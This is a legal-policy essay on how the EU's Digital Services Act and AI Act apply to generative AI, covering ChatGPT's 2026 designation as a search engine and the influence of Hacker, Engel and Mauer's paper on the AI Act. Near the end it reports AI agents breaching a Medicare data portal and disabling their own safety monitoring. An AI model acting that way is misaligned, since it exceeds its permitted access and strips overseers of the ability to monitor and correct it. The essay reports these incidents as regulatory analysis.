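The case for counting ChatGPT as a search engine is much stronger when it bases its answers on a web search than when it answers from memory. Under Recital 119 of the final AI Act, a chatbot may count as a search engine if it searches the web and combines the results into one answer. Lorente and Gardhouse also want to count ChatGPT when it answers from memory, on the grounds that a trained model stores and retrieves knowledge much as an index does. That stretches the definition too far, because the model doesn't search any websites then and usually can't identify the ones its answer came from.

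### What the Commission has done

The Commission can most easily apply the DSA to chatbots built into services already subject to the act's strictest rules. The Commission's guidelines for very large platforms and search engines treat creating and spreading AI-generated content as sources of systemic risk, according to *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using its right to data under the DSA to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

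After Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, generated illegal content that spread on X, the European Commission opened an investigation. Bassini and Palumbo argue that under the Digital Services Act (DSA) the Commission can act against X for integrating Grok, but not necessarily against Grok itself. They find it paradoxical that the DSA covers a chatbot inside a social network but not the same kind of chatbot offered separately. In 2023, Hacker, Engel and Mauer had already expected the DSA to apply once companies built models into platforms, but they wanted an amendment to make sure that it covered the models' output as it does users' posts.

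The biggest change came on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and OpenAI did not contest the description. The extra duties apply from January 2027, so as of December 2026 they are untested.

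The designation disproves the claim that the DSA cannot cover a standalone chatbot, at least for one that searches the web. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that most conversations may fall outside the DSA. It should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but may not when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because the DSA's risk assessments extend to "related systems". MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service and, if not, whether that leaves gaps.

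OpenAI would find it hard to separate answers based on web searches from those based on the model's training, because ChatGPT searches automatically for some answers and not others, and a single conversation can mix both kinds. Weber wouldn't know which kind of answer contained the claim about her bakery, and the source would make no difference to her customers.

Some of the duties also fit a chatbot badly. Very large services must offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that OpenAI could comply by letting people switch off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. But within a single conversation someone may reveal an illness or their politics, and the chatbot will use that information in later answers. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), Tobias Mast of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research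 considers the designation defensible, but notes that some rules don't fit perfectly because the EU built the DSA for services that distribute other people's content. This supports Hacker, Engel and Mauer's view that the DSA needed adapting.

ChatGPT's designation as a search engine also brings in only half of what Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed. OpenAI must assess risks and undergo audits, but the DSA's notice and action rules apply to hosting services and its trusted flagger rules to online platforms, and the designation doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is either. OpenAI might set up a similar procedure to reduce the risks it identifies, but the designation alone doesn't oblige it to act on Weber's notice.

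The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a platform instead, which would have made those procedures apply. But as Stan points out, this would also have implied that the model's output is other people's content, for which OpenAI is not liable. Bassini and Palumbo would accept lighter liability in exchange for binding duties, partly because nobody fully controls what a model writes. This would be a bad trade for Weber, because although she could complain quickly, OpenAI could publish the claim about her bakery to any number of customers before she found out, without owing her anything.

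## What the AI Act adopted, and how far the paper influenced it

### The Parliament's Article 28b

On 11 May 2023 the European Parliament's lead committees approved a draft of the AI Act with a new Article 28b, which required developers of all foundation models to check their training data for bias, keep the model safe, secure and reliable throughout its life, and have independent experts verify this. Hacker and colleagues finished the last version of their paper the next day. They described the draft's data governance duties and its rules on sharing information along the AI value chain as "in line with suggestions" of their own. They also preferred the draft's definition to the Council's, because the draft's depended on how general a model's output is.

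They still found the draft "ultimately unconvincing", because Article 28b also required developers to assess and manage reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, the environment and democratic institutions. In their view, this amounted to classifying every foundation model as high-risk, and developers would again have to analyse hypothetical harms, many of which would never occur. The comparison with high-risk classification goes a little far, because Article 28b had its own, shorter list of requirements, whereas the Council's draft had applied all the high-risk requirements to the model. But the duty to manage risks was the part of the Council's draft they had objected to most.

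The full Parliament adopted the draft in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A day later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), in which they graded ten developers on 12 of the draft's 22 requirements for foundation models. Some developers earned less than a quarter of the available points, and only one earned three quarters. But a developer that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on each requirement would have scored 42 out of 48, so the researchers concluded that compliance was feasible.

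This answers only part of the paper's argument about cost. Bommasani and colleagues chose requirements they could check from public information, mostly disclosures, and acknowledged leaving out some of the most substantive ones. Publishing test results is cheap, but the study doesn't show what it would cost to manage a model's foreseeable risks to democracy.

### Hacker at the Bundestag

On 24 May the digital affairs committee of the German Bundestag held a hearing on generative AI, for which Hacker answered 18 written questions. One was whether the EU needed a systemic risk analysis for AI like the one the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. Hacker thought society should analyse such risks, but that developers were "arguably not well-placed" to do it. He suggested leaving the analysis to the planned AI Office, national regulators or specialised NGOs. In reply to another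 question, he said it would be "plain wrong" to count generative AI as high-risk in principle.

Developers are badly placed to predict what thousands of customers will do, but they know far more than any regulator about what the model can do, and they can test it before release. An NGO needs access to a model to analyse it, and Hacker's answers did not propose giving outside analysts access. By December he was calling for a right of access for approved researchers.

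### The negotiations and Hacker's change of position

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a final text. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* describes how the talks nearly collapsed on 9 November, when member states opposed any rules for foundation models and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Germany, France and Italy led the opposition, under pressure from their AI companies.

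According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, Germany, France and Italy argued that the AI Act regulates applications of AI, and that the risks lie in those applications rather than in the technology. For the models, they wanted only a code of conduct. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that developers would have published technical data sheets with the results of bias studies and the model's intended uses. The governments' reasoning is close to the paper's. In May, Hacker had told the Bundestag that the Act should not "regulate models per se".

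Stanford CRFM, a research centre on foundation models, nevertheless listed Hacker's three-layer proposal among the academic arguments for binding requirements, next to the views of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. This was partly fair, since the paper's first layer consisted of binding duties for every model. On 1 December the centre published a compromise with two tiers. All developers would disclose information about their data, computing power, tests and known risks. Developers of models with a large impact on society would also have to test their models adversarially, admit external auditors and carry out the risk management that the paper opposed.

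By then Hacker no longer opposed it. At a press briefing on 7 December, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), he rejected self-regulation because a company can walk away from it, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk. That argument was consistent with the paper, but he also wanted risk management and adversarial testing for models trained with at least 10^24 computing operations. The Act uses the number of operations as a rough measure of a model's power. Spain, which was leading the Council's negotiations, had at first proposed a threshold of 10^26, a hundred times as high.

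The negotiators reached a deal the next night and set the threshold at 10^25 operations. Two days later Hacker (2023), in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, called the duties for models below it "extremely toothless". He argued that correcting an error once in the model is better than correcting it in a thousand applications, so the law should put the duty on the developer, who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Gebru and her co-authors had made the same argument against use-based regulation in April. Hacker now wanted mandatory adversarial testing for all foundation models. Although he had defended open-source developers against compliance costs in May, he also recommended banning the open release of fairly powerful models, starting at around 10^23 operations, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

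His view of what the rules would cost had changed too. In May he had warned that shortcomings in the Parliament's draft threatened to "derail AI development and deployment in the EU". In December he cited an estimate by the Future Society, a think tank, that rules like the Parliament's would add about 1% to the cost of developing a model at the 10^24 level. Such a model cost roughly €60 million, so compliance would cost about €600,000. A group of volunteers couldn't afford that, but they couldn't afford to develop the model even without the rules.

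Hacker doesn't mention a change of mind in either the statement or the version published on Verfassungsblog as *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). One likely reason for the change is that he was now thinking about different dangers. The paper's main examples were job applications and patient letters, where the harm depends on the setting. In December he was worried about models that help people write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. A developer can test for those abilities without knowing who its customers are.

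Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who spoke at the same briefing, attacked the paper's original premise without naming the paper. She found it strange to argue that a model has too many uses for anyone to foresee the risks, because that would make it high-risk by definition. She said that if a mountain spring is full of lead, you should clean the spring rather than make every household install a filter. She also wanted duties for downstream firms.

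### What the final Act contains

The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", although Hacker had advised the Bundestag to drop the similar term "general-purpose AI system" as too vague. Article 53 sets duties for providers of all such models, but exempts providers of open-source models from much of the documentation. Articles 51 and 55 add duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

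| What the paper proposed | What the Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define these models by the breadth of what they can do | The definition requires "significant generality" and competence at many distinct tasks | Matched |
| Apply high-risk duties only to high-risk uses | A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself | Matched |
| No risk management for the model itself | Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Rejected for the most powerful models |
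| Report on training data and performance | Documentation for regulators and downstream firms, and a public summary of the training data (Article 53) | Partly matched |
| List all training material that may be under copyright | A policy for complying with copyright law, and the same public summary | Partly matched |
| Audit training data for bias and correct it | Providers document how they look for bias, but need not correct it | Partly matched |
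| Cybersecurity duties for every model | Only for models with systemic risk | Partly matched |
| Publish greenhouse gas emissions | Providers document energy use, but need not publish it | Partly matched |
| Compel developers to help deployers comply | Duties to cooperate and share information (Articles 25 and 53) | Partly matched |
| Joint liability along the value chain | Nothing | Absent |
| Professional users disclose AI-generated content | Only for deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest (Article 50) | Partly matched |
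| Watermarks | Providers must mark output in a machine-readable way (Article 50) | Matched |
| Notice and action, with trusted flaggers | Nothing | Absent |
| No fundamental rights impact assessment | Required of public bodies and some private firms (Article 27) | Mostly rejected |

The Act rejects the paper's position on risk management but largely avoids the problem that prompted it. The Council's draft would have made developers consider every possible high-risk use. Article 55 covers only risks that arise from the abilities of the most powerful models and could spread widely. That is still vague, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide from July 2025, names four risks that companies must always examine. These are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company can finish that analysis,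 but it won't show whether a hiring tool rejects mothers. Under the Act, checking for that remains the job of whoever makes or uses the tool.

The cooperation duty in Article 25 has the same gap as the paper's proposal. If a firm turns a general system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give it information and technical help, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change. A chatbot maker that forbids hiring uses therefore owes the start-up with the résumé tool nothing under this rule. The start-up would still get the standard documentation under Article 53, but not help with its particular problem. The Act also lacks the court procedure that Hacker, Engel and Mauer designed for disputes over trade secrets.

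In early 2023, Hacker, Engel and Mauer ridiculed a plan to exempt AI-generated text from the high-risk rules if a human had reviewed it. Article 50 revives this idea in its labelling rule. A professional user who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest needn't disclose that the text is AI-generated if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exception makes more sense here, because an identifiable editor is answerable for mistakes. But it covers most of journalism, where the authors thought disclosure would help readers most.

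Hacker, Engel and Mauer had also opposed the fundamental rights impact assessment, partly because fundamental rights mostly bind the state. Article 27 requires the assessment of private firms only if they provide public services or use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) repeated the objection and added that this selection of firms is arbitrary, since AI in hiring carries a similar danger of discrimination.

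In their study, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, Hacker and his new co-authors also question a premise of the 2023 paper. The Act requires firms that use a high-risk system to monitor it, on the assumption that they know most about how it operates. Hacker and his colleagues call it "at least debatable" whether those firms consistently know most, and note that providers may sometimes be better placed. They suggest deleting the monitoring duty where ordinary liability law already imposes one. If they are right about who knows more, the case for placing most duties on those who use a system is weaker than it looked in 2023.

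### Which rules apply in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the labelling rules took effect on the same day. According to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes June 2026* (2026), providers of older systems had until 2 December to start marking the systems' output.

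The postponed high-risk duties for uses such as hiring don't apply until December 2027. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted these duties to be the main form of regulation, with only light rules for models. But a company with a very powerful model must already assess the model's systemic risks, while for at least another year the AI Act won't require a company that sells a hiring tool to manage the risk of discrimination.

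Hacker has since come to value the model rules. In *AI in EU Law* (2026), he suggests they may be the Act's most important addition and calls them "a much-needed AI safety regime". He thinks more general laws can deal with some of the other problems, such as false output and unauthorised copying.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are a hard case for rules based on how AI is used. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Other OpenAI agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring that year, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

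The paper's scheme would probably have missed both incidents. Its high-risk duties apply to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but an agent can do damage during a task that isn't on any list. The scheme also places duties on a deployer who knows the use better than the developer does, but here the developer was running its own agents. The minimum standards would have applied, but they cover biased data, harmful content and the model's security, and wouldn't have required OpenAI to check what an agent might do to other people's systems. Legislators could add agents with access to outside systems to the list of high-risk uses, but that would be close to regulating a general ability, since agents need such access for most useful work.

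Faroldi makes a broader version of this criticism in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026). He argues that the AI Act is designed for systems with a defined purpose, a limited range of foreseeable misuse and harms that regulators can estimate, and that agents have none of these. He thinks the rules on systemic risk share this weakness, but that seems too pessimistic, because a provider can test whether a model evades monitoring without knowing what task someone will give it. The European Commission already treats agents as covered by the Act, explaining in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

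The adopted rules also have a gap for models that a company never releases. The duties start when a provider places a model on the EU market. Recital 97 excludes models used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that only helps with the company's own research could therefore fall outside Article 55, even if it is the company's most powerful. The exclusion would be harder to claim after an agent had broken into a database of patients' records, because that would affect people's rights. Once a model is on the market, Article 55 also covers risks from its development, including those that arise inside the company.

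### Evidence of influence

The table shows considerable overlap between the paper and the Act, but most of the shared ideas were already in circulation. The Commission had based its 2021 proposal on how AI is used, and the Council's 2022 draft already required developers to cooperate with downstream firms. The Act's documentation rules cover the "provenance" and "curation" of training data, words that the paper also used. But this kind of documentation is older than the paper. Stanford CRFM traced its own, similar list partly to model cards, a standard format for describing AI models that researchers proposed in 2018.

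The three layers can't have shaped the Parliament's draft, because Hacker, Engel and Mauer added them in response to it. The proposal on training data is more likely to have done so, since the paper contained it before the Parliament's committees voted. But Gebru and her co-authors had asked for something similar in April, and the final Act reduced the duty to documentation.

Others may also have influenced the two tiers. Open Future states in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* that key elements of its July 2023 proposal had reached the Spanish compromise text by mid-November. The popularity of ChatGPT also gave legislators an obvious reason to act without anyone's proposal. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that it took legislators by surprise.

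Overlap between the paper and the Act would be stronger evidence of influence if it included ideas that few others had. The Act contains none of the paper's most distinctive proposals, which were trusted flaggers for chatbots, protective orders borrowed from American courts, and joint liability along the value chain. Hacker pressed for trusted flaggers again after the December deal, citing the paper, but the final text left them out.

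Citations show that people in the debate knew the work. The Stanford compromise was aimed at the negotiators and appeared a week before the deal, so Hacker's proposal was at least part of the argument they were hearing. But it reached them as support for binding rules on models in general, not for the paper's particular version.

The Bundestag hearing is the clearest documented evidence that the paper reached lawmakers. The committee received long extracts from it, including the three layers and the plan for content moderation. The Bundestag had no vote on the AI Act, but the German government did, through the Council. Six months after the hearing, the government was arguing for self-regulation, which Hacker opposed. Proving that EU legislators used the paper would require an amendment, a negotiating document or a parliamentary briefing that credits it. Until someone checks those records,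 the paper's direct influence on the Act is unproven, but not ruled out.
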